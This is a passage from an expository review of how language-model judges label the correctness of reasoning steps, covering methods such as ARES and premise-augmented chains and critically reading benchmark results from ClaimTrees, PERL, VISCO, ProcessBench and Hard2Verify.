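4. Repeat for the remaining steps, then average each step's $N$ probabilities.

Suppose the judge gives step 2, "3 × 5 = 18", a score of 0.2. Step 2 then stays in about 20% of the draws. If step 3 gets 1 when step 2 is present and 0 when it is not, its overall score is 0.2. Step 4 uses only the rolls, so it keeps its score of 1.

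Step 5, which says there are enough pieces for 35 guests, can also get a score of 1, because a capable judge can work out from the problem that there are 39 pieces even when the false total is removed. Weiqiu You and colleagues call a step unsound if the correct claims before it do not entail it, so a true conclusion with a faulty derivation passes if it also follows from those claims. Mukherjee and colleagues and Pandit and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which step 5 is incorrect.

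### What the guarantee covers

The draws are independent and each gives a number between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average can stray from its expected value, therefore applies to the estimate $\hat\tau_k$:

$$\Pr\bigl[|\hat\tau_k - \tau_k| \ge \varepsilon\bigr] \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The chance that any of the $m$ estimates is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $m$ times as large. To keep it below $\delta$, it is enough to take

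$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ten steps with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives 265 draws. Fifty steps need only 346, because the number of steps appears inside a logarithm. A post on DebugML, the researchers' blog, gives the bound for a single step, which needs 150 draws.

The guarantee covers only the accuracy of the estimate, so it holds for any entailment model, even one that answers "very likely" to every question. Such a judge would give every step a score of 1, and the estimate would be perfectly accurate. ARES can therefore certify what a judge's answers imply when combined in this way, but it can certify that the chain is sound only if those answers are right, as they might be if they came from a logic solver. The guarantee also assumes that the given facts are true.

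It also does not cover the final labels. To turn scores into labels, the researchers choose the cut-off that gives the best macro-F1 on one fifth of the labelled chains, then test it on the rest. They do this five times, using a different fifth each time to choose the cut-off.

Many draws contain the same premises, so the program can reuse the judge's answers. On ten-step logic chains, ARES needed about 6% of the theoretical number of queries, or roughly 16 per step, while stepwise labelling needs one. Reducing the draws from 265 to 17 lowered macro-F1 from 0.931 to 0.922 on these chains and from 0.640 to 0.595 on a set of mathematical solutions.

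### A rule that does not exist

*ClaimTrees* is a set of artificial logic puzzles built to contain inherited errors. Each puzzle has a starting fact, such as "I have D8", and rules such as "D8 → U8", which means that U8 follows from D8. The symbols are meaningless and the rules are in random order, so a judge can't rely on background knowledge or follow the list in order. The researchers write a chain that applies one rule after another, then delete one rule from the context. The step that uses the missing rule is wrong, and so is every step after it.

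In one example, the rule AZ → SG does not exist. The table gives the labels for four consecutive steps, with the ARES score in brackets.

| Step | Key | ARES | All earlier claims | Given facts only | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. VD → H3 gives H3 | correct | correct (0.79) | correct | incorrect | correct |
| 6. H3 → AZ gives AZ | correct | correct (0.82) | correct | correct | correct |
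| 7. AZ → SG gives SG | incorrect | incorrect (0.00) | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| 8. SG → C6 gives C6 | incorrect | incorrect (0.00) | correct | incorrect | correct |

A judge that checks each step against all earlier claims does not use the labels it gave those claims. It rejects step 7, which claims SG, but accepts step 8 because SG is still in the text and the rule SG → C6 exists. The one-shot judge makes the same mistake. ARES gives step 7 a score of 0, so it leaves SG out of the premises for step 8.

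A judge that sees only the given facts avoids this problem but has to derive everything from them. For step 5 it would need to apply five rules in a row, and it wrongly rejects the step. The researchers also tested four older methods that compare claims in pairs, two from the ROSCOE toolkit and two from ReCEval. Two of the four methods accept all four steps, and the other two give the same labels as the judge that sees only the given facts.

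The scores for steps 5 and 6 are below 1 because ARES kept each given fact with probability 0.95 in the main experiments. Step 5 needs five rules and the starting fact, and all six are present in 74% of draws. Step 6 also needs step 5, so it should score lower, but it scores slightly higher. The judge probably accepted AZ in some draws where H3 was missing. Steps in ClaimTrees restate what they start from ("I have H3, I use rule ..."), and the judge may have treated that restatement as a given fact.

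### Chains of up to 50 steps

With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ARES has a macro-F1 of 0.903 on ClaimTrees, compared with 0.628 for one-shot labelling and 0.491 for checking against all earlier claims. A separate test varied chain length. In the table below, the ARES column is for the version that always keeps every given fact, and the last column is a calculation explained after the table.

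| Steps | ARES | One-shot | Given facts only | All earlier claims | Perfect judge of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.673 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 0.750 | 0.616 | 0.538 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.978 | 0.586 | 0.522 | 0.440 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.971 | 0.482 | 0.499 | 0.387 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 0.385 | 0.486 | 0.340 | 0.38 |

A judge that sees all earlier claims scores almost exactly the same as a perfect judge of validity, so its lower scores on longer chains need not mean that longer chains confuse it. About half of the steps in these chains are unsound, but only the first unsound step fails to follow from the text above it. In a chain of $L$ steps, a perfect judge of validity therefore finds one of $L/2$ errors. Its F1 is $4/(L+2)$ for "incorrect" and $2L/(3L-2)$ for "correct". For ten steps, these are 0.33 and 0.71, which average 0.52.

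So up to about 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini made almost no mistakes in judging validity, but the answer key used a different standard, which counted inherited errors as wrong. The model's score fell as the number of inherited errors grew, because a judge of validity accepts them by definition.

The one-shot judge does a little better than that. If it accepted all the sound steps, its recall implies that it found about 2.7 of the 5 unsound steps in ten-step chains, but only 1.4 of the 25 in fifty-step chains. Every step after the first error in these chains is unsound, so a judge that kept repeating "incorrect" after its first rejection would have been right each time. The one-shot judge had its own earlier "incorrect" label in its context, but in the long chains that label had very little effect on the later ones. More label carry-over would have improved its score here. Part of the low score may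 also be because the judge sometimes returned the wrong number of labels.

The same pattern in the key limits what the result shows about ARES. A judge that checked each step against all earlier claims, then rejected everything after its first rejection, would do about as well as ARES on these chains without any draws. The experiment shows that a judge has to carry its verdicts forward to later steps if the standard is soundness, but unbranched chains can't show that ARES is the best way to do this.

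A control experiment confirms that inherited errors cause the gap. When the researchers inserted false steps that no later step used, ARES scored between 0.965 and 1.000, checking against all earlier claims scored between 0.982 and 0.989, and one-shot labelling scored between 0.967 and 1.000.

The researchers also tried branching puzzles with three or five starting points and paths of three or five steps. ARES again scored highest, from 0.88 to 0.94. They conclude that longer paths hurt the other methods more than extra branches do, but this is hard to see in their numbers. With longer paths, the one-shot score falls from 0.875 to 0.796 when there are three starting points and rises from 0.770 to 0.881 when there are five. Many of the standard deviations are above 0.1.

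### A recipe without its cilantro

*CaptainCookRecipes* is a better test of whether a judge can tell which steps an error affects. The researchers took recipes from CaptainCook4D, a dataset that records which cooking actions must come before others. They turned each dependency into a rule, listed the ingredients as given facts, and deleted one ingredient. Every step that needs the missing ingredient becomes unsound, as does every step that depends on an unsound step. Other steps remain sound, even if they come later.

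In an omelette recipe without cilantro, the first step, chopping the cilantro, is unsound. Cracking the egg, taking a tomato, adding pepper and cutting the tomato are sound. Beating the contents of the bowl is also unsound because the cilantro should already be in there, and every step after that depends on the beaten eggs, so 12 of the 16 steps are unsound.

ARES labels all 16 steps correctly. The one-shot judge accepts every step and so gets 4 right. The judge that sees all earlier claims gets the first 8 right, including the rejection of "heat the oil". It then accepts the next step, cooking the tomatoes, because the text includes the claim that the oil is hot, and it accepts every step after that.

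This example also shows how a graded scale can cause later false steps to be kept. Cooking the tomatoes scores 0.01, so scooping them out of the pan should score about the same or less, but it scores 0.21. The judge probably rated the step "unlikely" when it should have rated it "very unlikely", and ARES turns "unlikely" into a 20% chance of keeping the step.

Over the whole dataset, ARES scores 0.633 with GPT-4o-mini, far below its 0.903 on ClaimTrees. DebugML attributes the lower score partly to the fuzzier logic of cooking.

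### Where the advantage disappears

The experiments also used two existing benchmarks. *PRMBench* pairs correct mathematical solutions with versions that contain errors, and its chains have about ten claims. *DeltaBench* has much longer chains. The table gives macro-F1 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 4B, the smaller Qwen 3 model from the previous section.

| Dataset and judge | ARES | One-shot | All earlier claims | Given facts only |
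|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees, GPT-4o-mini | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.491 | 0.619 |
| ClaimTrees, Qwen 4B | 0.723 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.521 |
| Recipes, GPT-4o-mini | 0.633 | 0.530 | 0.428 | 0.589 |
| Recipes, Qwen 4B | 0.517 | 0.366 | 0.384 | 0.367 |
| PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.596 | 0.484 |
| PRMBench, Qwen 4B | 0.636 | 0.675 | 0.641 | 0.530 |
| DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.708 | 0.381 | 0.699 | 0.594 |
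| DeltaBench, Qwen 4B | 0.498 | 0.494 | 0.506 | 0.579 |

The paper's text credits ARES with the best GPT-4o-mini scores on both benchmarks, but on PRMBench one-shot labelling is level with it. With Qwen 4B, one-shot labelling is ahead by 0.039, more than twice the standard deviation of either score. On DeltaBench, ARES beats one-shot labelling by a wide margin with GPT-4o-mini, but checking against all earlier claims does almost as well as ARES. (The DebugML post instead has one-shot labelling matching ARES there, which contradicts the paper's table.)

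The paper's abstract reports an average of 0.721 with GPT-4o-mini, about 8 points above the best competing method on each dataset. About 85% of that lead comes from ClaimTrees, a dataset the researchers designed to expose the other methods' weakness.

Weiqiu You and colleagues explain the small gaps by noting that errors spread less in naturally occurring chains and that annotators do not always mark the steps that inherit them. If inherited errors are rare, ARES has little to add. If they are common but the answer key lists them as correct, ARES loses points each time it rejects one, and the benchmark can't show whether ARES's labels are better. DebugML suspects the second problem on DeltaBench, where the first error has a reliable label but later ones do not.

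ARES also depends on how good the judge is. Qwen 4B often accepted whatever claim came next, and no choice of premises can correct that. A trained process reward model scored 0.733 on ten-step ClaimTrees chains when used as the judge in ARES, and 0.715 when it saw all earlier claims. This gap is much smaller than the one with GPT-4o-mini. The reward model's recall implies that it rejected at least 44% of the unsound steps even when it saw all earlier claims, so ARES had fewer mistakes to prevent.

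In a last test, the researchers used ARES to pick the correct solution from pairs in PRMBench. When they compared the average scores of all steps, ARES was right 73% of the time and checking against all earlier claims was right 79% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. When they compared only the scores of the last steps, ARES was right 66% of the time and the other method 24%. Random choice would give 50%, so the 24% probably reflects ties that counted as failures. Ties can occur because both versions of a solution can end with a step that follows from the one before it, and a judge of validity will give both steps full marks. If all the remaining pairs were ties and were settled by coin flips, the 24% would rise to about 62%.

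### When the judge drops a true step

Removing rejected steps protects the judge from false premises, but if the judge wrongly rejects a true step, every later step that depends on it loses its support. A careful judge will then reject those steps too, which is reasonable given the steps it has left. For the sound steps of a chain, this is the worst case of the two-state model, in which the judge never recovers from a mistake.

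Stepwise labelling without labels can't fail in this way, since the true step stays in the text whatever the judge thought of it.

Probabilistic dropping is meant to reduce the damage. In a ten-step example chain, each step needs the one before it and scores 0 if that step is missing. With hard dropping, the judge keeps a step if its score is above 0.5 and removes it otherwise. The table gives the score of step 10 in three cases, using values from the seven-point scale.

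| Judge's answers | Hard dropping | Probabilistic dropping |
|---|---|---|
| All steps are sound, and each gets "likely" (0.8) | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| All steps are sound, but step 2 gets "somewhat unlikely" (0.4) and the others "very likely" | 0 | 0.40 |
| Step 2 is wrong but gets "somewhat likely" (0.6), and the others get "very likely" | 1 | 0.60 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, both methods wrongly reject step 10 in the second case and wrongly accept it in the third. Without correcting the judge's mistake about step 2, probabilistic dropping carries the judge's uncertainty into the later scores, so a cut-off of 0.3, for example, would correctly accept the chain in the second case. But small uncertainties also add up. In the first case, the scores fall below 0.5 at step 4, although the judge rated each step as likely to follow.

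The researchers compared the two kinds of dropping on ClaimTrees by having GPT-4o-mini answer either on the seven-point scale or with yes or no. They also compared keeping every given fact with keeping each one 95% of the time. The scores are macro-F1.

| Steps | Seven-point, all facts | Yes/no, all facts | Seven-point, 95% of facts | Yes/no, 95% of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.891 | 0.854 | 0.902 |
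| 10 | 0.936 | 0.962 | 0.931 | 0.948 |
| 20 | 0.978 | 0.963 | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 30 | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.929 | 0.956 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 0.886 | 0.867 | 0.888 |

According to the paper's text, the seven-point scale with all facts consistently does best, but in the table yes-or-no answers lead at 5 and 10 steps, and the two are nearly equal at 30 and 50. With yes-or-no answers and all facts kept, every draw is the same as long as the judge answers consistently, so one query per step is enough. On these puzzles, the single-query version of verified-premise labelling therefore works about as well as the full method. The researchers point out that soundness is unusually clear-cut in ClaimTrees, because a rule is either in the list or not, and that graded answers may be more useful where soundness is ambiguous.

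Leaving out 5% of the facts amounts to planting false rejections. A strict judge would then find full support for a sound step 25 in only 26% of draws. With the seven-point scale, the omissions lower the score at every length, but by at most 0.042. The loss is probably small because unsound steps score close to 0, so a low cut-off can still separate them from sound steps with weakened support.

ClaimTrees also understates the harm that false rejections can do, because each chain has a missing rule and rejecting every step after that point is correct. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps whose premises are all present, and each false rejection removes the support for every later step, so the judge rejects those too. On average, it would mislabel 5.6 sound steps in a fifty-step chain with a planted error at step 26, compared with 19 in a fifty-step chain with no errors.

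*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deleting doubtful claims from an answer before a person reads it. In the paper's example, an earlier filtering method deletes the second of two expressions for the slope of a line but keeps the next step, which begins "Setting these equal". The new method uses GPT-4o to work out which claims support which, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it.

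Rubin-Toles and colleagues also offer a guarantee that ARES lacks, about whether the remaining claims are correct. For each of a set of labelled examples, they find how strict the filter has to be for everything it keeps to be correct and supported. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, they would then use the 90th of these settings, ordered from lenient to strict. A new answer from the same source as the examples then has at least a 90% chance of being free of errors after filtering. This is an average over problems, so it doesn't guarantee the same chance for any particular chain. On mathematical problems, they reached 90% while keeping at least 80% of the original claims.

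## Tests on mistakes that models make by themselves

Researchers who delete a rule from a puzzle know in advance which steps will inherit the error, but when a model makes a mistake by itself, those steps have to be identified afterwards. Mukherjee and colleagues use language models for most of this work. The models identify which earlier steps each step uses, then check the step against those alone.

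### Checking a step against its premises

They call a chain with these links added a *premise-augmented reasoning chain*. The procedure has four parts:

1. For each step, ask the judge which earlier steps it directly relies on.
2. Show the judge only the step and ask whether its calculations are right.
3. Show the judge the problem, the step and its premises, and ask whether the step follows. The prompt tells the judge to assume that the premises are correct.
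4. If a step passes both checks but one of its premises is incorrect, mark it as an inherited error. A program does this by following the links.

In the bakery chain, the judge should name steps 1 and 2 as the premises of step 3. The addition 24 + 18 = 42 is right and uses the numbers in the premises, so step 3 passes both checks. The program then marks step 3 as an inherited error because step 2 failed, and marks step 5 the same way because it uses step 3. Step 4 uses only step 1, so it stays correct.

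ARES hides rejected steps from the judge, while this method shows them to the judge with an instruction to trust them. A wrong label on step 2 can't influence the judge when it checks step 3, but it can still make the final label on step 3 wrong, through the program. Since no query depends on another step's label, the checks can run at the same time.

The method needs accurate links between steps and their premises. On GSM8K, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in the answer key, and 86% of the premises it named were in the key. Mukherjee and colleagues worry mainly about missing premises, because a judge can't verify a step without them, and they consider extra ones harmless. This is true of the checks themselves, but in the last part of the procedure an extra link can pass an error label to a step that never used the faulty step.

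### An answer key written by a model

The researchers built a dataset called PERL to test the method. Llama 3.1 8B wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K, from MATH (a set of competition problems) and from two large collections of training problems. The dataset has 203 chains with right answers and 214 with wrong ones. It also has 190 chains that were correct until GPT-4o planted an error and changed the later steps to match.

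OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference premises and error labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with 4 of the premise annotations and 5 of the error labels. This puts the error rate of the error labels at about 7%, but with so few samples the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 15%.

In the baseline, the judge sees the problem and the chain so far, without labels for the earlier steps, and classifies the latest step as correct, a mathematical error, a logical inconsistency or an inherited error. Mathematical errors and logical inconsistencies count as one category in the scores. The table gives the percentage of steps classified correctly in the GSM8K chains with natural errors.

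| Judge and what it sees | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Inherited errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chain so far | 96 | 48 | 13 | 54 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94 | 55 | 45 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chain so far | 97 | 61 | 12 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89 | 75 | 58 | 75 |

The averages fit a mix of about 34% correct steps, 36% steps with their own error and 30% inherited errors. With that mix, more than four fifths of GPT-4o's overall gain comes from inherited errors, which the program labels so that the judge no longer has to track which steps depend on a mistake. The researchers attribute the gain to judges doing better without distracting context, but only the smaller rise from 48% to 55% is a direct test of this.

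The 13% also understates how often GPT-4o noticed that something was wrong. A judge that calls an inherited error a logical inconsistency has rejected the step, but it gets no credit. The baseline prompt makes this mix-up likely because it lists using a wrong earlier value as a logical inconsistency and using a wrong intermediate result as an inherited error. The same prompt tells the judge to consider only whether the current step is valid, and a judge that takes this literally will accept every inherited error.

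The method lowers accuracy on chains with right answers. On such chains from MATH, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 92%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91% to 51%. When a step is wrongly rejected, the program also marks every step that depends on it. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, these losses outweighed the gains, and its average accuracy over all chains fell from 60% to 55%. Verified-premise labelling also risks spreading errors in this way when it drops a true step.

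### Are planted errors easier to find?

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that tests with planted errors overstate how accurate judges are. On GSM8K, GPT-4o, given each step's premises, classified 87% of steps correctly in chains with planted errors and 65% in chains with errors that models made by themselves. On MATH the gap was smaller, with 77% and 70% classified correctly.

Part of the gap probably comes from the share of correct steps in each set, not from how hard the errors are to spot. These averages include correct steps, which most judges label well. Qwen 2.5 7B, shown the chain so far, accepted every step in the GSM8K chains with right answers, so it seems to reject very little. Such a judge scores close to the share of correct steps. Qwen scored 54% on the planted chains and 41% on the natural ones, so the planted chains probably have a larger share of correct steps. GPT-4o's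 gap with the same prompt was 21 points, and the difference in share could account for much of it.

The problems also differ. GPT-4o planted errors in chains from problems that Llama had solved correctly, while the natural errors come from problems that Llama got wrong, which are likely to be harder for a judge too. A fairer comparison would use planted and natural errors in solutions to the same problems, with the first error at the same step.

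### Judges that expected too much spreading

An older study, *VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), seems to show the opposite weakness. It tested 24 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, as judges of short reasoning chains about pictures. It used 1,645 answers from seven models, with 5,604 steps in total and at most five per chain. Three trained annotators labelled the chains that contained errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 before they resolved their disagreements.

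Errors in these chains tended to occur together, but the judges' labels clustered much more strongly than the human labels. In one example, a judge rejected step 5 because of a mistake in step 4, although step 5 used only step 3.

Wu and colleagues measured the clustering with an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds ratio here is the odds that a later step is incorrect if an earlier one is incorrect, divided by the odds that it is incorrect if the earlier one is correct. A value of 1 means no association. The table shows the calculation for 100 invented pairs of steps.

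| | Human labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Later step incorrect when the earlier step is incorrect | 15 of 30 | 12 of 15 |
| Later step incorrect when the earlier step is correct | 7 of 70 | 4 of 85 |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 81 |

This judge has a far higher odds ratio than the human annotators, but it rejects fewer later steps, 16 compared with 22. So a judge can miss many errors and still exaggerate how much those errors spread. The judges in VISCO did both, since they also labelled steps incorrect less often than the annotators.

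A high odds ratio could also come from chains that a judge finds suspicious throughout. To rule this out, the researchers had language models insert an error into the middle sentence of correct chains and leave the other sentences unchanged. The judges then rejected many more of the other steps, especially those after the inserted error.

This is stronger evidence, because the later steps are the same in both versions, but the reason for the judges' verdicts is still uncertain. For example, a correct chain of reasoning about a bakery might give 15 buns in step 2 and add 24 + 15 = 39 in step 3. Changing only step 2, to 18 buns, leaves step 3 true but in conflict with step 2. A judge may reject step 3 because of that conflict, without treating the error as having spread.

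### Why the two studies disagree

Mukherjee and colleagues found judges that missed inherited errors, while Wu and colleagues found judges that reported inherited errors where there were none. Both teams tested GPT-4o, so differences between models probably do not fully explain the differing results.

The answer keys follow different standards. PERL counts inherited errors as a kind of error, in line with soundness. Under the VISCO prompt, the judge should assess each step in isolation, by the facts and calculations it contains. A judge that rejected 30% of the steps after a mistake, regardless of the prompt, would miss many inherited errors in PERL and reject many steps in VISCO that are correct by themselves.

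The chains also differ in how much their steps depend on each other. Mathematical steps usually need the results of earlier ones, but sentences about a car's colour and its position can both come directly from the same picture. Wu and colleagues also found that judges had particular trouble checking claims against images. A judge that can't see the mistake clearly may rely instead on whether the text as a whole seems trustworthy.

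The most relevant difference for label carry-over is whether the judge sees its earlier verdicts. In VISCO, the judge labels and explains every step in a single answer, so when it judges step 5, its label and explanation for step 4 are already in its context. The PERL baseline doesn't show the judge its earlier verdicts, so carry-over can't occur. Excessive spreading appeared in VISCO, where carry-over was possible, as one would expect if carry-over caused it.

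I would not put much weight on that match, though, because the standard, the task and the format all changed together.

 

### Judging whole solutions or single steps

Several studies directly compare the two ways of asking. Tyen and colleagues (2023) noticed that using one query per step produces more false alarms on error-free chains, and later results show a similar trade-off.

Guo and colleagues collected 204 solutions to competition problems from two reasoning models and had mathematics graduate students label them. Of the 146 solutions that needed a definite answer, 80% had the right one but only 40% had sound reasoning. The researchers then varied whether the judge assessed the whole solution or each step, and whether the prompt listed common errors, such as circular reasoning and guessing from examples. The scores are F1 for identifying flawed solutions, in percent.

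| Judge | Whole | Stepwise | Whole, with list | Stepwise, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

Judging the solution step by step helps three of the four judges without the list and all four with it. But for every judge except o1-mini, adding the list to the whole-solution prompt helps more than splitting the solution into steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash gains almost nothing from judging step by step once it has the list.

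This F1 score also penalises false alarms only lightly, because most of the solutions are flawed. A judge that rejected everything would score 75 on the 146 problems with a definite answer. Stepwise judging rejects a solution if any step fails, so it tends to reject more solutions, which helps its score when most are flawed. Guo and colleagues report the largest gains on solutions with more than nine steps, but those scores are simple fractions such as 6/7 and 8/9, which suggests that the group is very small.

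*ProcessBench* gives a more balanced test because it scores error-free and faulty chains separately. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues had judges check one paragraph at a time, with the earlier accepted paragraphs in view, and stop at the first rejection. They compared the results with published scores for judges that read the whole solution. The table gives both scores as percentages, whole-solution first and stepwise second.

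| Judge and problems | Error-free chains accepted | First errors found | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, grade school | 98.4 → 98.9 | 61.4 → 67.6 | 75.6 → 80.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, olympiad | 88.5 → 84.0 | 33.7 → 49.4 | 48.9 → 62.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grade school | 96.9 → 92.2 | 66.2 → 68.6 | 78.6 → 78.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, olympiad | 90.0 → 64.6 | 30.9 → 57.0 | 46.0 → 60.5 |

On olympiad problems, both judges find many more first errors but also reject more error-free chains. Llama's rejection rate for error-free chains rises from one in ten to more than one in three. Balanced F1 still rises because the whole-solution judges were so poor at finding errors. Whether the extra rejections are acceptable depends on how the labels will be used.

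Fang and colleagues also compare their method with premise-augmented chains, using scores that Mukherjee and colleagues had published during peer review. For Qwen 2.5 72B on MATH, keeping all accepted paragraphs scores 75.2, keeping only the premises scores 66.5 and keeping the whole solution scores 60.7. Fang and colleagues attribute the lower score for premises to missed premises. But *ProcessBench* scores only the first error, so it doesn't measure the labelling of inherited errors, which accounted for most of the gain from premises in PERL.

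These scores also cannot measure how wrong labels affect later ones. Until the judge rejects a step, recursive labelling would only add the word "correct" beside each step, and verified-premise labelling would remove nothing.

### Rewriting a proof before checking it

Mistakes in natural proofs are often hard to spot because they depend on two separate passages. In one olympiad solution that Barkallah and colleagues describe, an early result shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. Their method rewrites the proof as modules with stated premises, so the judge receives the early result right beside the argument that misuses it.

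They tested this on Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini. They ran each method eight times and counted a step as incorrect if any run marked it incorrect. Compared with a majority vote, this rule misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. Both the modular method and ordinary one-shot labelling found around 90% of the incorrect steps, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

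Checking the steps separately explains only part of the improvement. When the model graded the whole rewritten proof in a single query, it still did better than one-shot labelling of the original. Checking the original steps one by one, with or without the rest of the solution in view, did worse than the full method. So stating the assumptions in the rewritten proof seems to matter a good deal, whether the judge checks the steps separately or in a single query.

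Errors in research mathematics are harder to find. On 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs. In another test, expert referees had found 24 errors in 16 proofs from a project that tests AI systems on research problems. Using GPT-5.5, a single run of the modular method found 66% of these errors, compared with 54% for direct judging, a difference of about three errors. The two methods had almost the same precision.

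### Scores on Hard2Verify and ProcessBench

In 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges on Hard2Verify. They asked a judge for the first error directly, and also had it label every step in one answer and took the first step it rejected. The table gives balanced F1 for some of the judges.

| Judge | All steps | First error, asked directly | First error, from step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
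| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 53.1 | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 2.5 | 7.3 |

Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores show how judges differ but not how well the best judges can do now.

Labelling every step helped the strongest judges find the first error, but it raised balanced F1 for only 12 of 23 models and lowered it for the other 11. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a judge inspect each one more closely, which helps only if the judge can check the step.

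The weak judges mostly failed by accepting nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and found only 10% of the incorrect ones. On *ProcessBench*, which has easier problems and solutions, the same model had a balanced F1 of 58. Seed-OSS-36B accepted a general claim proved for only one input, and a proof by cases with a case missing. Such steps contain nothing plainly false, so a judge has to notice that part of the proof is missing.

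Taking the majority label for each step from up to 16 samples of gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting gave no meaningful gain over using one sample. Letting the model reason for longer raised its balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9. We would expect this if the samples at the lowest setting mostly made the same mistakes.

Pandit and colleagues also tested models as judges of their own solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions, which suggests that those errors were hard to see and not only that Gemini favoured its own work. All three models tested on their own solutions usually labelled a larger share of their steps correctly than they had written correctly. This comparison somewhat overstates how well they judge, because a model that accepts all its own steps without checking them gets a labelling score equal to its writing score.

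*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives results for two small judges on only the faulty chains in *ProcessBench*. Qwen 2.5 7B found the first error in 52% of the grade-school chains, 38% of those from MATH and 33% of those from Omni-MATH. Mistral Small 24B did slightly worse on each. Guessing from position alone reaches at most 19 to 23%, so both judges made some use of the steps' content. These figures aren't comparable with the balanced F1 scores above, because the judges never had to decide whether a chain contained an error.

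Newer models also still find it harder to locate the first error than to label steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers models that use tools such as search, Gemini 3 Flash Preview labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that an early mistake leads to others and hides the original cause. But the gap might arise simply because finding the first error takes several correct labels in a row. Two independent labels with 81.6% accuracy are both right 66.6% of the time.

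### Where the first mistake arises

The earlier the first mistake comes in a chain, the more labels inherited errors and label carry-over can affect. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on two sets of competition problems. They split its reasoning at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro label each segment, and people checked the labels. More than 85% of the changes from a valid segment to an invalid one came in the first 30% of the chain.

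"Early" here means early as a share of the chain's final length, which the mistake itself may affect. Incorrect chains were much longer than correct ones, mostly because the model kept going after its mistake. A mistake at segment 10 is halfway through a chain that stops at segment 20, but it falls in the first fifth if the model continues to segment 50, trying to make its solution work.

The number of errors found also depends on the labelling rule. Zhu and colleagues call a segment invalid if it introduces an error that prevents the model from reaching the right answer. Under this rule, 43.5% of the incorrect chains had exactly one invalid segment, and the reasoning after it was often coherent but built on a false premise. Annotators following the Hard2Verify instructions would also mark every later segment that relied on the mistake as incorrect, so they would count many errors in the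 same chains.

Solutions in Hard2Verify, by contrast, usually begin well and go wrong after a few steps, with most incorrect labels in the middle. These solutions are proofs written up like exam answers after the model has done its thinking, so the false starts may already be gone. On *ProcessBench*, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* found that knowing where errors tend to occur gives no advantage over random guessing. Early first mistakes therefore seem to be typical of some kinds of chain, particularly long, unedited reasoning, and a judge shouldn't assume them everywhere.

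Zhu and colleagues also had the model continue several times from the last valid segment before each mistake. In more than 20% of the failed chains, at least one new attempt reached the right answer. Some of these mistakes were therefore bad luck more than a lack of ability, and a model judging its own work has a reasonable chance of catching them. When every new attempt fails, the model may miss the mistake as a judge for the same reason it made it.

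## Experiments on whether a judge is swayed by its own earlier output

A judge's context can contain its own verdicts on earlier steps and, if it also wrote the chain, its own reasoning steps. No one appears to have changed the correctness labels in a judge's context while keeping the chain the same, so nobody knows how strongly earlier labels influence later ones in recursive labelling. The available evidence comes from similar tasks, such as labelling what each step does, deciding a series of cases, or continuing a long calculation.

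### A labeller with and without its own labels

The closest match on real chains is *ARBOR* (October 2026). Its labeller, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, assigns each step one of seven roles, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking a result or restating one. It labels fifteen steps at a time and receives its own labels for the previous fifteen. *ARBOR* compares several versions of the prompt on 40 chains per task. Each version's score is the share of steps whose label matches a reference label, ignoring differences that don't affect the rest of the method.

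| Task | Prompt only | Own labels added | Own labels and examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (PlanBench) | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.889 |
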